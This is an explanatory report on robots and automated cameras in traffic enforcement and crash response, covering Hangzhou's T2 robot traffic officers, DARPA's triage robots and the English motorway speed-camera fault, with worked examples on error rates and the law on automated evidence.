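# Autonomous robots in traffic enforcement and roadside emergency response

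## What the machines do and what the law asks of the officers they assist

Police forces, ambulance services and road authorities now do part of their work on the roads with machines that sense, move or report without a person steering them. Wheeled robots warn e-bike riders at junctions in China, cameras record speeding drivers, drones fly to emergency calls in the United States, and cars in Europe call the emergency number after a severe crash. Police still make the arrests, and medics still treat the injured. The machines' share of the remaining work varies widely, which is easiest to see by following one crash and one traffic offence step by step.

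### A crash, step by step

At two in the morning, a car hits the barrier of an unlit motorway and stops across the outside lane with its lights out and its driver unconscious. Someone or something has to detect the crash and alert the emergency services, and help has to reach the scene. Someone then has to assess the scene and the driver's injuries, protect the scene from approaching traffic, and treat the driver.

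Handbooks for the emergency services divide the work in much the same way but start at different points. The European Transport Safety Council's report on its REVIVE project starts with the emergency call and goes on to dispatch, travel, assessment of the scene, triage (sorting the injured by urgency), extrication and treatment. *Best Practices in Traffic Incident Management* (2010), from the US Federal Highway Administration, starts a step earlier, with detection and verification. The difference matters on an empty road at night, where there may be nobody to see the crash and call for help.

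The steps also overlap, and protection comes sooner than a bystander might expect. *First Response to Road Crashes*, a Global Road Safety Partnership manual for people who come upon a collision, requires a safe site before any rescue. Helpers look after their own safety first and make the wreck visible so that nobody else drives into it. All of this has to happen quickly. *Emergency Response*, a guide from the International Road Assessment Programme (iRAP), repeats a World Bank list of what good care after a crash depends on, including efficient notification, fast transport of qualified staff and correct diagnosis.

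Machines do best at the start of this sequence. A car with eCall, the European system that calls the emergency number after a severe crash or when someone presses a button, can detect and report a crash even if nobody inside is awake. Roadside sensors can detect stopped vehicles. A drone may arrive before any patrol car, but it can only provide video, not treat the injured. Protecting the scene takes both machines and people. A control room can light a red X above the blocked lane in seconds, but a crew has to place cones and park a fire engine across the carriageway.

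Machines can do some of the assessment too, so far mostly in exercises. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its Triage Challenge in Texas in November 2026. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes the scenario as a tornado that had just struck an open-air market and left 54 simulated casualties, some in collapsed buildings and cellars, others slumped in cars. A University of Maryland team won with custom-built drones and three of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (2025) presents a system built for the same challenge that splits the job between drones and ground robots. The drones find people quickly and view each of them from above. The ground robots then drive up and stand still beside each casualty to keep their cameras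 and other sensors steady.

People still treat injured drivers on the motorway, and medics treated the casualties even in the DARPA exercise that paired them with machines. DARPA gave the machines points for finding and sorting casualties, and a fifth of the score depended on how many of the severely injured the medics treated in time. DARPA did not begin looking for machines that could do more until May 2026. Peck (2026), in *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties*, described the aim as "medicbots" that would drag the wounded to safety, inject drugs and splint broken limbs.

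### An offence, step by step

A traffic offence involves fewer steps. For example, when an e-bike rider crosses a junction without a helmet, an officer detects the offence, warns the rider, stops them, identifies them and imposes a penalty. The officer can end the process at any point, and a verbal reprimand may be enough.

In Hangzhou, traffic robots identify riders without helmets, e-bikes carrying passengers, vehicles over the stop line and pedestrians crossing against the signal, according to *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. The robots issue a polite recorded warning but take no further action if a rider ignores it. Human officers still handle enforcement, as Popa (2026) noted in *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*.

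Speed and red-light cameras detect a violation, identify the vehicle by its number plate and lead to a penalty by post, without a traffic stop. People review the evidence before the penalty is sent. In Manteca, California, the city's contractor checks the speed, the timing of the lights and the clarity of the driver's picture. The police then confirm the violation and compare the picture with the registered owner's licence photograph. In Portsmouth, Virginia, the rules in *Automated School Zone Photo Speed Enforcement* (2023) require a police officer to approve every citation and sign a statement on it. Drivers there receive only warnings for the first 30 days after a camera is installed.

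Neither the robot nor the camera can stop anyone. A driver pulls over for an officer because the officer can compel it, so the law on the use of force underlies every roadside stop. AAMVA, the association of North American motor-vehicle authorities, wants automated enforcement to add to police staffing, not replace it. This policy fits the facts, since photographing a drunk driver doesn't get the driver off the road.

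### What "autonomous" covers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed a vocabulary for these machines with the armed forces and industry. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008) is old for robotics, but its distinctions still fit current machines well. Under *remote control*, a person watches the machine directly and steers it continuously. In *teleoperation*, the person relies on sensory feedback, such as the machine's camera feed, and either steers or sets one small goal after another. Both are forms of remote operation, in which a person at a distance controls the machine and makes the decisions.

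A *semi-autonomous* machine works alone between human instructions. A *fully autonomous* one completes its mission without human intervention, adapting to conditions, though only "within a defined scope". A supervisor, in NIST's sense, monitors one or more robots, sets their missions and can assign an operator to a robot in difficulty. The operator is the person at the controls. An autonomous system is one that can carry out a task without a person steering each action, even if people set the task or supervise it.

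Cao Hui, of the manufacturer SUPCON Information, told Reuters that the Hangzhou robots operate autonomously from seven in the morning to six in the evening. Here "autonomously" means that they move between pre-set positions at a junction without remote control. But police teams monitor the robots and dispatch them from a central platform, which makes them supervised machines in NIST's terms. The robots also recognise offences and warn offenders automatically, while the police decide whether to punish anyone.

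"Autonomous" often describes how a machine moves rather than what it decides, probably because onlookers can see movement. A drone may fly itself to an address, but a dispatcher decides to send it and a pilot decides where to point the camera. A speed camera never moves, and hardly anyone would call it autonomous, yet it has more power than the drone over the person it records, because its measurement starts a process that can end in a fine.

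NIST's framework separately rates the difficulty of the mission, the difficulty of the surroundings and the robot's independence from people. A robot that rolls between marked spots all day could rate high on independence and low on the other two. DARPA measured autonomy as a share of time, giving 15 bonus points to teams whose machines ran in autonomous mode for at least 60 per cent of the joint exercise. When a police force or a manufacturer calls a machine autonomous, it helps to ask which step the machine performs alone and who can overrule it.

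### False alarms and missed detections

A *false alarm* is a report of an offence, crash or emergency that did not happen or that needed no response. A *missed detection* is a real offence, crash or emergency that the system does not report. A typical detector compares a measurement with a threshold that somebody has to set, and moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error tends to increase the other.

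Suppose that cars in one region call for help whenever they slow sharply enough, and that they record 1,000 hard jolts in a month (the figures are invented). Twenty come from crashes that injure someone, and 980 from potholes, kerbs and emergency stops. With a high threshold, the cars call for help after 14 of the 20 crashes and 10 of the harmless jolts, which gives six missed detections and ten false alarms. The manufacturer then lowers the threshold to reduce the missed detections. The cars now call for help after 19 of the crashes, but also after 150 harmless jolts.

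Of the 169 calls that now reach the emergency operators, about one in nine is real. The detector still makes no call for 85 per cent of the harmless jolts, but these outnumber injury crashes by 49 to one, so even a modest error rate produces far more false calls than real ones. Any system that looks for rare events has the same problem.

A better sensor, or a second signal such as the firing of an airbag, can reduce both missed detections and false alarms. With a given sensor, though, whoever sets the detection threshold for use on the road has to decide how many false alarms one extra detection is worth. DARPA made the same kind of decision in its scoring rules. In the test of finding casualties, teams had 15 minutes, earned more points for early finds, and lost points for each false report of a casualty. In the test of assessing injuries, teams lost points for missing assessments just as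 they did for wrong ones.

The right setting depends on what follows from an alarm. A mistaken spoken warning briefly irritates an innocent rider, a mistaken fine leaves someone to pay or appeal, and a missed crash can lead to a death. Human review helps only with false alarms. The officer in Portsmouth who inspects each image can reject them, but never sees a speeding car that the camera failed to record. Missed detections are also harder to count, because counting them requires a separate record of what happened on the road, and often there is none.

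### Force and the duty to help

*Use of force* means physical coercion by police, from restraint to lethal force, and the law allows it only under stated conditions. The central international text is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990). Officers must, as far as possible, try non-violent means first, and any unavoidable force must be proportionate to the offence and the legitimate aim. They may fire at people only in narrow circumstances, chiefly an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and may intend to kill only when that is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". They must report injuries and deaths, and governments must provide an effective review. Amnesty International's guidelines (2017) group the same requirements under legality, necessity, proportionality and accountability. The *Basic Principles* are not a treaty, but according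 to Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*, it is widely agreed that many of the key norms bind states under international law. National courts have added their own tests. The *Basic Principles* apply to officers who exercise police powers, especially arrest and detention. Under that wording a robot is not an officer, but the person who sends or controls it usually is, and the duty to try non-violent means first remains with that person.

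A *duty to render aid* is a legal or policy duty to help an injured person or to summon help. Under the *Basic Principles*, police who have used force must ensure that medical aid reaches anyone hurt "at the earliest possible moment". That text does not cover drivers, whose duties come from traffic laws that differ from place to place. Bystanders matter too, whether or not a law obliges them to act. Global Road Safety Facility's *Post-crash emergency response toolkit* (2021) has a separate heading for care by lay people, ahead of professional work at the scene. Nutbeam and Fenwick, in *What to do in the first 5 minutes*, advise that safe, simple actions early on give the injured a better chance, and that a person who helps in good faith is very unlikely to face legal consequences. Machines can meet the duty only in part. Almost any machine with a modem can summon help, but helping in person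 takes hands and some judgement about what might make an injury worse, so a car with nobody aboard can call for help but has no one to care for the injured.

### The choice of cases

The ten cases below come from public roads, streets and police operations, so they exclude DARPA's competition. They cover the tasks that machines have taken on, from spotting a missing helmet to calling an ambulance. The selection favours places where someone other than the operator has examined the system or at least asked about it. *交警机器人在20多个城市上岗，现场看它如何指挥交通* (赵 and 何, 2026), a video report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, says that more than 20 cities have traffic-police robots. Hangzhou represents them here because Reuters questioned the manufacturer there and tried to check its figures.

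Two of the cases, the 2023 collision of a Cruise driverless car with a pedestrian and the Dallas police's use of a robot to kill a suspect, are far from routine traffic work. They are included because they severely test the duty to help and the limits on force, unlike routine uses such as a robot reminding people about helmets. The selection favours places that publish records, a bias that is hard to avoid, so American and European systems are overrepresented relative to their share of the world's machines.

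## The robot traffic officers of Hangzhou

Hangzhou's traffic police put 15 wheeled robots on duty on 1 May 2026, the first day of China's Labour Day holiday. They stationed the robots, T2 models from the local firm SUPCON Information, around West Lake, in the lakeside shopping district and at junctions on the main roads.

The city started with one robot, Hangxing No 1, whose first day at Binsheng Road was 1 December 2025, according to a city government notice, *Hangzhou debuts first AI traffic officer* (2025). People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) reports that development began that June and that the team collected more than 1,200 hours of traffic data at 28 junctions before settling on a design. The robots then worked at two half marathons in March and April, according to 徐 (2026) in *全国首支机器人交警中队,正式上岗*, a report on the squad's first day.

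### How the T2 works

The T2 is 1.88 metres tall, weighs 98 kilograms and has two jointed arms on a four-wheeled base. Cameras and radar feed an onboard computer, whose vision software identifies riders, vehicles and pedestrians and checks them for a short list of offences, such as a missing helmet or a wheel over the stop line. *Robot traffic police deployed in Hangzhou* (2026), another city notice, says the robots mostly guide visitors at West Lake and the zoo, while at the big junctions they concentrate on missing helmets, overloaded bikes and illegal parking.

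The robot has a data link to the junction's traffic lights and performs the matching arm gesture from a library of eight, which follow the Ministry of Public Security's standard. Under article 38 of China's Road Traffic Safety Law, the directions of a police officer at the scene override the lights. Whether a robot's directions do too does not matter as long as its gestures match the lights. The question would arise if the link failed and the robot waved traffic through on red, a fault that would also be far more dangerous than a mistaken reminder about a helmet.

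The robots use a large language model to answer questions. A visitor taps a button on the touchscreen and asks the way, and the model uses the request, the robot's location and live traffic data to suggest a route, in speech and on the screen. Giving directions may be the robots' most popular service. In *杭州街头来了机器人“交警”*, an article for Zhejiang's legal newspaper, 陈 and 李 (2026) reported that people asked for directions 430 times at one junction near the Lingyin temple in the first three days of the holiday. The service worked less well in noisy places, where some tourists could not make themselves understood. In September the police added a directional microphone, support for English, and a model that generates a follow-up question when a request is vague.

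The same upgrade changed how the robots move. Previously, a robot at its post faced more or less one way and covered one side of the junction. *“杭警智行”交管机器人升级版上岗* (王 and 李, 2026) describes an upgraded robot on Jiangnan Avenue turning east to send e-bikes back behind the line, then west to hurry pedestrians over the crossing. It can now plan a path between posts, stop for obstacles, wait for the green light before it crosses and vary the time it spends at each post.

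The central platform from which police monitor and dispatch the robots also connects them to the traffic police's "digital duty room", according to 王, 郑 and 李 (2026), in *“杭警智行”交管机器人亮相全国舞台*. 骆 and 李 (2026), in *劝导交通违法23万余次 这位“交警”又有新技能*, give the robots' working hours as 7.30 a.m. to 6.30 p.m., with a midday break for charging. If those hours are right, People's Daily is wrong to call the monitoring "round-the-clock", because a T2 would not be on duty to detect a rider without a helmet at ten at night.

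### From the stop line to the warning centre

People's Daily described a typical offence at the corner of Tiyuchang Road and Yan'an Road during the evening rush. A rider had stopped beyond the line, so the robot asked "the gentleman in black" to move back behind it and thanked him for his cooperation. He did so at once, which ended the matter.

The robot addresses people by describing their clothes, which lets it speak to strangers without identifying them. This can fail in a crowd, where two riders may be wearing black and the wrong one may move. A directional loudspeaker helps only if the two are some distance apart.

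If the rider stays put, the robot repeats the reminder. After three reminders without a correction, the system stores a record and sends it to the early warning centre of the city's traffic police. 徐 calls this record a *xiansuo* (线索), a clue or lead, which is much weaker than a finding of guilt. Popa notes that a person at the centre decides what happens next. That person presumably considers whether the images show an offence, whether the police can identify the rider, and whether the case is worth pursuing, since the Road Traffic Safety Law sets the penalty for most offences by pedestrians and e-bike riders at a formal warning or a fine of 5 to 50 yuan.

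The three-reminder rule suits people who are standing still. A pedestrian who crosses on red reaches the far kerb before a third reminder, and a rider without a helmet leaves when the light changes. Many offenders will therefore hear one reminder and never enter the files. The police totals cover only reminders and questions answered. The number of files the robots have sent, and how many led to a penalty, would be a better measure of their role in enforcement than the number of reminders.

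### The published counts

The first count, from the holiday, was 11,897 warnings in three days, or one every 1 minute 43 seconds, according to eWeek's *China Deploys ‘Robot Police’ to Manage Holiday Traffic Surge*, which cited *The Straits Times* and *Hangzhou Daily*. On 26 June, People's Daily reported more than 25,000 warnings in 647.7 hours of service and gave the same rate. By 20 August, SUPCON had told Reuters the total was more than 170,000. In mid-September, the police reported more than 230,000 warnings, along with 11,000 enquiries and other services to the public, according to *更全面了！杭州“钢铁交警”升级，开展交通违法劝导23万余次* (盛 and 李, 2026).

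Dividing each total by 15 robots and by the days since 1 May makes the counts comparable. The last column assumes that every robot works eight and a half hours every day.

| Source | Period | Warnings | Per robot per day | Average gap between a robot's warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eWeek | First three days | 11,897 | 264 | 2 minutes |
| People's Daily | To 26 June | 25,000 | 29 | 17 minutes |
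| Reuters | To 20 August | 170,000 | 101 | 5 minutes |
| 盛 and 李 | To mid-September | 230,000 | 112 | 4½ minutes |

The June figure is out of line with the others, almost certainly because People's Daily printed totals from early May as if they ran to late June. The 647.7 hours come to about 43 hours for each of the 15 robots. That is 45 minutes a day over the eight weeks to 26 June, but 8.6 hours a day over the five days of the May holiday, which matches the eight to nine hours that 徐 gives for a robot's shift.

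The three numbers in that article do not quite agree. A total of 25,000 warnings in 647.7 hours is one every 1 minute 33 seconds, but the quoted rate of one every 1 minute 43 seconds would give about 22,600. The quoted rate fits the first three days better. At that rate, the 11,897 warnings from those days would take 340 hours, or 7.6 hours per robot per day, which is a little short of a full shift. 陈 and 李 had already quoted the rate on 6 May, alongside a figure of nearly 4,000 warnings a day, so it describes a holiday crowd. It must also be a rate per robot, because one warning every 1 minute 43 seconds from the whole squad would total only about 300 a day.

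Over the summer the average gap between warnings was more than twice as long. Riders may have behaved better, or there may have been fewer riders once the tourists left. Days that robots spent indoors because of rain or repairs would also lengthen the average gap. It is also unclear whether three reminders to one stubborn rider count as one warning or three.

Most of these numbers seem to come from a single source. Four of the Chinese reports, from May to September, list the same contributor, 李梦珅, in their bylines as a *tongxunyuan* (通讯员), a title that Chinese newspapers usually give to someone who writes from inside the organisation being covered. The same figure in several newspapers is therefore not independent confirmation. Reuters tried to check SUPCON's figures but could not verify them, and the Hangzhou traffic police did not answer its request for comment.

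### What "95 per cent accuracy" could mean

SUPCON says the robots recognise offences with more than 95 per cent accuracy. Strictly, accuracy is the share of all judgements that are correct, including judgements that a rider has done nothing wrong. By that measure, a robot that never warned anybody would be 98 per cent accurate if only two riders in a hundred lacked a helmet.

Suppose instead that 10,000 riders pass the robot in a day, and that it correctly judges 95 per cent of those with helmets and 95 per cent of those without (these figures are also invented). The table shows how the result changes with the share of riders without helmets.

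| Riders without a helmet | Correct warnings | Missed detections | False alarms | Share of warnings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (2,000) | 1,900 | 100 | 400 | 17% |
| 2% (200) | 190 | 10 | 490 | 72% |

The software is the same in both rows, but as more riders wear helmets, a larger share of the warnings goes to people who are wearing them. The robot is meant to improve riders' behavior, so this share would rise if it succeeded.

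The real robots probably give fewer false alarms than this. Each gave about 264 warnings a day during the holiday, fewer than the 490 false alarms in the second row. Even if every warning was a mistake, a robot passed by 9,800 law-abiding riders in a day would have wrongly warned only 2.7 per cent of them. So either the junctions are quieter than in the example or "95 per cent" means something else. It could be the share of warnings that are correct, in which case about 11,500 of the 230,000 warnings by September were wrong. It could also come from a test on stored images, where offences may be much more common than on the street. The Reuters story does not define the figure, and one figure for all offences could hide large differences between them, since a wheel over a painted line is probably easier to recognise than a dark helmet on dark hair.

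The main safeguard against such errors is the person at the warning centre. The three reminders before a file add less protection than they would if they were independent, because they come from the same cameras and software within a minute or so. A system that mistakes a dark helmet for hair the first time will very likely do so again. If each reminder had an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong once in 8,000 times. Because they are not independent, the chance of a wrong file could be much closer to 5 per cent.

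### A fall of 40 per cent, compared with what?

SUPCON also says the robots helped to cut monthly cases of helmetless riding and of vehicles crossing stop lines by more than 40 per cent. This is the most important claim made for the robots, because Cao Hui of SUPCON says they are meant to give a timely reminder before bad behaviour becomes a habit. If the claim is correct, they have helped to reduce these violations substantially without fining anyone.

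The figure is hard to interpret with either May or April as its baseline. If it is May, the first month with the full squad, some of the fall is just tourists going home after a major holiday. If it is April, the robots were not yet on regular duty, so someone else must have done the counting and the comparison mixes two methods. Any comparison that runs past September has a further problem, because robots that can turn to face the whole junction will record more offences even if riders behave as before.

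Comparison with similar junctions that have no robots would settle much of this. In an invented example, a junction has 1,000 cases a month before its robot arrives and 580 afterwards, a fall of 42 per cent. Over the same period, cases at similar junctions without robots fall by 30 per cent because of hot weather, school holidays or a helmet campaign. Without the robot, the first junction would have had about 700 cases. The robot's own effect is the drop from 700 to 580, or 17 per cent, which is useful but less than half of the 42 per cent fall.

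Choosing the junctions at random would be better still. Police tend to send new equipment to the worst junctions, where an unusually bad month is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one whatever the police do. A trial was possible in Hangzhou, where the developers had studied 28 junctions and had 15 robots to place. It could also have recorded what riders do after the robot leaves and whether they take their helmets off at the next corner. Experiments elsewhere have tested whether people obey robots, but they cannot provide the missing count for Hangzhou.

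The claim about police time has the same weakness. 骆 and 李 report that the robots "optimised" the load on officers at key junctions by 30 to 50 per cent at peak hours, but they don't explain how this was measured. Officers do say that the robots give them time for other work, which is easy to believe when the robots give directions in their place.

### Chinese law on automated evidence

Article 41 of China's Administrative Penalty Law, in force since July 2021, applies when an authority uses electronic monitoring equipment to record the facts of an offence. The equipment must first pass a legal and technical review. It must meet the relevant standards, stand in a reasonable place and carry clear signs, and the authority must publish its location. The record must be true, clear, complete and accurate. An official must check it, and it cannot serve as evidence for a penalty unless it passes.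 The authority must also inform the person promptly and make it easy to look up the record and contest it. These rules fit the speed and red-light cameras that lead to fines.

A robot that only speaks seems to fall outside these rules, because it imposes no penalty. English reports call its reminders "warnings", but in Chinese administrative law a warning, *jinggao* (警告), is the lightest formal penalty. The police call what the robots do *quandao* (劝导), which is closer to "urging" or "advice". A rider whom a robot mistakenly reminds to wear a helmet therefore has no decision to appeal against, and article 41 sets no standard of accuracy for the reminder. The nearest legal basis for these reminders may be the traffic police's duty to educate. Article 7 of a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, *中华人民共和国道路交通安全法(修订草案)*, would require them to promote knowledge of traffic law while they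 carry out their duties, and promoting that knowledge is most of what the T2 does.

The robot's file on a rider who ignores three reminders is harder to classify. If the police treat it only as a lead and send an officer who sees the rider offend again, the penalty is based on the officer's evidence. If they punish the rider on the robot's record alone, article 41 should apply in full. The article's drafters evidently had fixed cameras in mind, and the duty to publish a location is hard to apply to a robot that changes posts during the day, although the police could publish a list of the posts.

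A second obstacle is that the T2 mostly addresses pedestrians and e-bike riders, while the clearest national basis for penalties from traffic cameras, article 114 of the Road Traffic Safety Law as amended in 2021, deals with motor vehicles. The law classes most e-bikes as non-motor vehicles. Article 41 covers monitoring that follows national laws or regulations, so the case for fining pedestrians and e-bike riders on a robot's record alone looks weak, at least under national law. Popa argues that leaving the decision to a person keeps Hangzhou within Chinese policing law, which gives coercive powers to officers, not equipment. That seems right as long as officers treat the robot's file as a lead.

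### Other cities and known faults

At least one other Chinese city had a traffic robot before Hangzhou's squad started work in May. A Xinhua photograph on the website of the World Internet Conference (2026) shows one with the badge number R001 on a road in Wuhu, Anhui province, on 10 January 2026. Similar machines have appeared in Kashgar and Ordos, according to eWeek's *China’s Robocops Are Scaling Up After 170,000 Traffic Warnings*. In August SUPCON counted nearly 50 of its own robots in about eight cities and expected almost 200 by the end of the year. Chinese state media gave a higher total of more than 20 cities that month, probably because they included other manufacturers' robots. Baoshan district government's *Humanoid robots direct traffic in Shanghai* describes two humanoid robots from one such manufacturer, SkyEnGen, that direct traffic near an exhibition centre in Shanghai.

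Most of the newer robots do the same work as the T2. In Jingzhou, Hubei province, a robot called Xiao'an began work at the east gate of the old city on 3 October, in time for the National Day crowds. People's Daily Online's *Smart traffic police robot directs traffic in Jingzhou, C China's Hubei* (2026) describes a rider who was startled by its voice, then smiled and took a helmet out of the bicycle basket. Hangzhou's robots worked beside West Lake during the same holiday, according to 杭州网's *最萌“打工人”执勤！国庆西湖边偶遇机器人“交警”* (2026).

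Shenzhen has gone further. According to Shenzhen Daily's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang* (2026), a robot has run a junction in Longgang district since March with no traffic police on site, and the authorities plan to use robots to check for drink-driving, take the first steps at accident scenes and collect evidence. Collecting evidence would clearly bring the robots under article 41. A drink-driving check also needs someone who can make a driver stop and take the test.

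Manufacturers are also considering foreign markets. Zhang Guibing of AiMOGA, a robotics company backed by the carmaker Chery, told Reuters that police robots would suit the heat of the Middle East and the long rains of Southeast Asia. Zhang expects exporting them to be harder than selling cars, because the robots would have to work with each country's police computer systems and comply with its data-protection rules.

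Cao told Reuters that strong sunlight, rain and extreme temperatures can still affect the T2's cameras and radar, although the company has tested the robots for thousands of hours, some of them in bad weather. The September upgrade addressed the other two admitted faults, poor hearing and a view of only one side of the junction. The limited view must have caused a great many missed detections between May and September, which counts of warnings don't include.

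The reports from Hangzhou mention no collisions, wrongful fines or arm signals that conflicted with the traffic lights. However, almost all of these reports come from state media or the police, and a robot that warns the wrong rider leaves no record unless the rider complains.

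## Speed and phone cameras that lead to fines

A driver can lose money, a licence and even a job because of a speed camera's mistake, so the legal requirements for these cameras are much stricter than those for Hangzhou's robots, which only give reminders. Police in Britain have used speed cameras since the early 1990s, and few machines on the road are subject to so many checks. In December 2025, the government disclosed a fault in English motorway cameras that nearly all of these checks had missed for years.

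### From a measurement to a penalty

Under section 20 of the Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988, a court cannot accept a camera's speed reading unless the government has approved that type of device and the police have met the conditions of the approval. According to a Home Office answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Safety* (2025), this *type approval* is meant to ensure that equipment is robust enough to provide evidence.

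Type approval applies to a camera model, so each individual camera also undergoes *calibration*. A technician compares its readings with known speeds, normally once a year, and issues a certificate. Avon and Somerset Police's *Speed camera certificates* provides these certificates online, including those for the HADECS3X motorway cameras that turned out to have the fault.

Many fixed cameras also measure speed a second way, without the radar. The camera takes two photographs a known time apart, and marks painted on the road show how far the car moved between them. If the marks are two metres apart and the car moves four marks along in half a second, it is travelling at 16 metres a second, or about 36 mph. A radar reading of 50 mph for the same car would be clearly wrong.

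The evidence then goes to the police, who examine it and decide what to do, as the government's guidance page *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly* explains. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and major A roads, supplies cameras but has no power to prosecute. A Home Office answer published by Beyond the Vote (2025) refers to national police guidance under which forces should act proportionately and consider the circumstances of each offence. Under that guidance, enforcement normally starts at 10 per cent over the limit plus 2 mph, or 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. The margin protects drivers from small measurement errors but lets some real speeding go unpunished.

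In England and Wales, the police normally have 14 days to get a notice to the car's registered keeper, who must then say who was driving. The driver may be offered a speed awareness course or a fixed penalty of £100 and three points on the licence. A driver who disputes the offence has to refuse the offer and go to a magistrates' court, and can then appeal to the Crown Court. Losing in court can cost far more than £100, so some drivers who think the camera was wrong presumably pay anyway. This weakens the last check in the series, the one that worked in the English case.

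### How the English cameras and signs fell out of step

On busy motorways, overhead signs change the speed limit to suit the traffic. Speed cameras have to apply the limit that drivers can see and allow for the moment when it changes. *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!*, an account of the fault by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, describes a grace period that is supposed to stop cameras from activating just after the limit changes.

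National Highways' *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) attributes the wrong detections to an occasional slight delay between the cameras and the signs. The transport minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament in *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network* that some drivers did not get enough time to respond to a new limit, and that the cameras detected others as speeding when the limit had already changed.

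A hypothetical example shows both errors. A sign changes from 40 to 60 mph, and a driver accelerates to 58. A camera still applying the old limit records the driver as 18 mph over. In the second case, the sign drops from 60 to 40 just as a driver passes under it at 58. A camera that enforces the new limit immediately catches a driver who had no chance to slow down.

In both cases the camera measures the speed correctly but applies the wrong limit. Calibration and a second measurement from photographs would not reveal the error, because both test only the speed. A police reviewer would probably see a clear picture of a car doing 58 mph and a record of a 40 mph limit. To find the error, the reviewer would have to compare the time of the photograph with a reliable second-by-second log of what the sign showed. Lord Hendy, another transport minister, told the House of Lords that the problem arose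 from "the interaction of two systems", according to the debate reprinted by Parallel Parliament (2026). Tests of each system on its own can therefore miss the error.

### How many drivers, and for how long

National Highways identified about 2,650 wrong activations since 2021, or about one in 2,300 of the more than 6 million activations on the affected roads. The Department for Transport's *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue* (2026) reports 154 affected cameras, on 10 per cent of the motorway and major A-road network. Fewer than 2,650 drivers were wrongly penalised, because the police do not act on every activation, but none of these official documents gives the number.

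The government's preferred comparison was that the cameras cover only 0.2 per cent of England's roads. This is true but not very informative, because the total includes every country lane. One in 2,300 is a better measure of the overall error rate, but the errors occurred in the moments around a change of speed limit, and the share of activations that were wrong in those moments must have been much higher.

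The small numbers help explain why nobody noticed. If the 2,650 errors were spread evenly, each camera made about 17 in nearly five years, or roughly one every three months. A police force would have seen an occasional complaint that the sign had shown a different speed limit, and a guilty driver might make the same complaint.

The discovery came from one such complaint, by a driver who challenged a speeding offence on the M5. National Highways then found the same fault elsewhere. Most of the dates below come from Lightwood's statement. The January 2025 date comes from Tracey Westall's independent review, as quoted in *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026), a post on a blog highly critical of National Highways.

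| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The upgrade of the cameras begins |
| January 2025 | National Highways first learns of a problem |
| 10 September 2025 | National Highways tells the Department for Transport about a fault on the M5 |
| 13 October 2025 | Ministers learn that the fault is national |
| 17 October 2025 | National Highways tells its supplier to stop sending variable-limit data to the police |
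| 15 December 2025 | National Highways tells the public |
| 17 November 2026 | The government announces the end of the cameras' type approval |

The fault therefore went unrecognised for at least four years, and perhaps more than five, depending on the results of the search of records from 2019 and 2020. The nine months from January to October 2025 are harder to excuse. At the average rate of 1.5 a day, the cameras would have produced about 400 more wrong activations in that time. Westall found ten missed opportunities to deal with the problem, and criticised National Highways for making wrong assumptions about the fault's cause and scale and for its limited use of data.

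Ministers also chose to wait two months before telling the public. Lightwood said that announcing the problem before a solution was ready might undermine confidence in enforcement and change how people drove. This argument has some merit, because a camera deters drivers who believe it works. But during the delay, people with undeserved points on their licences continued to face the consequences, perhaps including higher insurance premiums, while the government knew that some of those points were wrong.

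### Redress, and the fix that failed

The government promised to refund fines, remove points and correct wrongful prosecutions. Police forces were to contact the drivers, starting with the most serious cases. Drivers with other losses, such as the cost of losing a licence, could claim from National Highways. In a January 2026 answer about insurance premiums, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Speed Limits* (2026), Lightwood said the company would consider each claim individually. Lord Burnett pointed out in the Lords that drivers often cannot discover why a premium has risen, and Lord Hendy replied that comparing one year's premium with the next might serve as evidence. AutoSpies' *UK Dismantles Errant Speed Cameras After Issuing Over 2,600 Bogus Tickets* (2026), a repost of an Auto Express article, reports that the wrongly fined drivers had been refunded by November 2026.

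The fault affected one activation in 2,300, but the police could not quickly separate good evidence from bad, so they lost a large part of the good evidence too. The National Police Chiefs' Council told the affected forces to cancel all pending cases, including those the fault had not affected. Tens of thousands of drivers had their speed awareness courses cancelled, and the police dropped thousands of fixed penalties and prosecutions. Most of these drivers had probably been speeding, and many more people benefited from the cancellations than the fault had harmed.

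In December 2025, National Highways and the minister said a solution was ready for use. National Highways described it as a data check that would ensure nobody was wrongly prosecuted. Ten months later, when asked what share of the cameras had it, the roads minister Justin Madders said it was "undergoing thorough testing" (quoted in Ames, 2026, *Speed camera go-slow continues*).

The testing uncovered a possible second fault from the same 2019 upgrade, and the Home Office revoked the cameras' type approval. Jervis (2026) reported in *154 speed cameras deactivated as drivers are wrongly fined* that this in effect made them unusable for catching speeding drivers. National Highways is ending its enforcement arrangement with the cameras' supplier, Verra Mobility. The loss may extend beyond speeding. Ames notes that these cameras can also catch drivers who ignore a red X over a closed lane.

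Type approval eventually provided a way to withdraw the bad system, but it had not caught the fault before the system was used on the road. The Home Office was already reviewing the approval standard in November 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Roads* (2025). An obvious addition to the standard would be to test the camera and the sign together, with the limit changing while cars pass.

Other countries have had failures at different stages of enforcement. In Ireland, the state auditor found that defects in just two fixed cameras had invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences, Cunningham (2026) reported in *C&AG*. South Australia's police had to withdraw more than 8,000 fines, worth 4.7 million Australian dollars, in November 2026 because of an error in how they tested mobile cameras, according to Cedar News' *SA Police forced to tear-up more than 8000 Speeding Fines* (2026). As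 the Australian case shows, a fine can fail even if the speed reading was right, because the police also have to show that they tested the camera properly.

### Cameras that look for phones and seat belts

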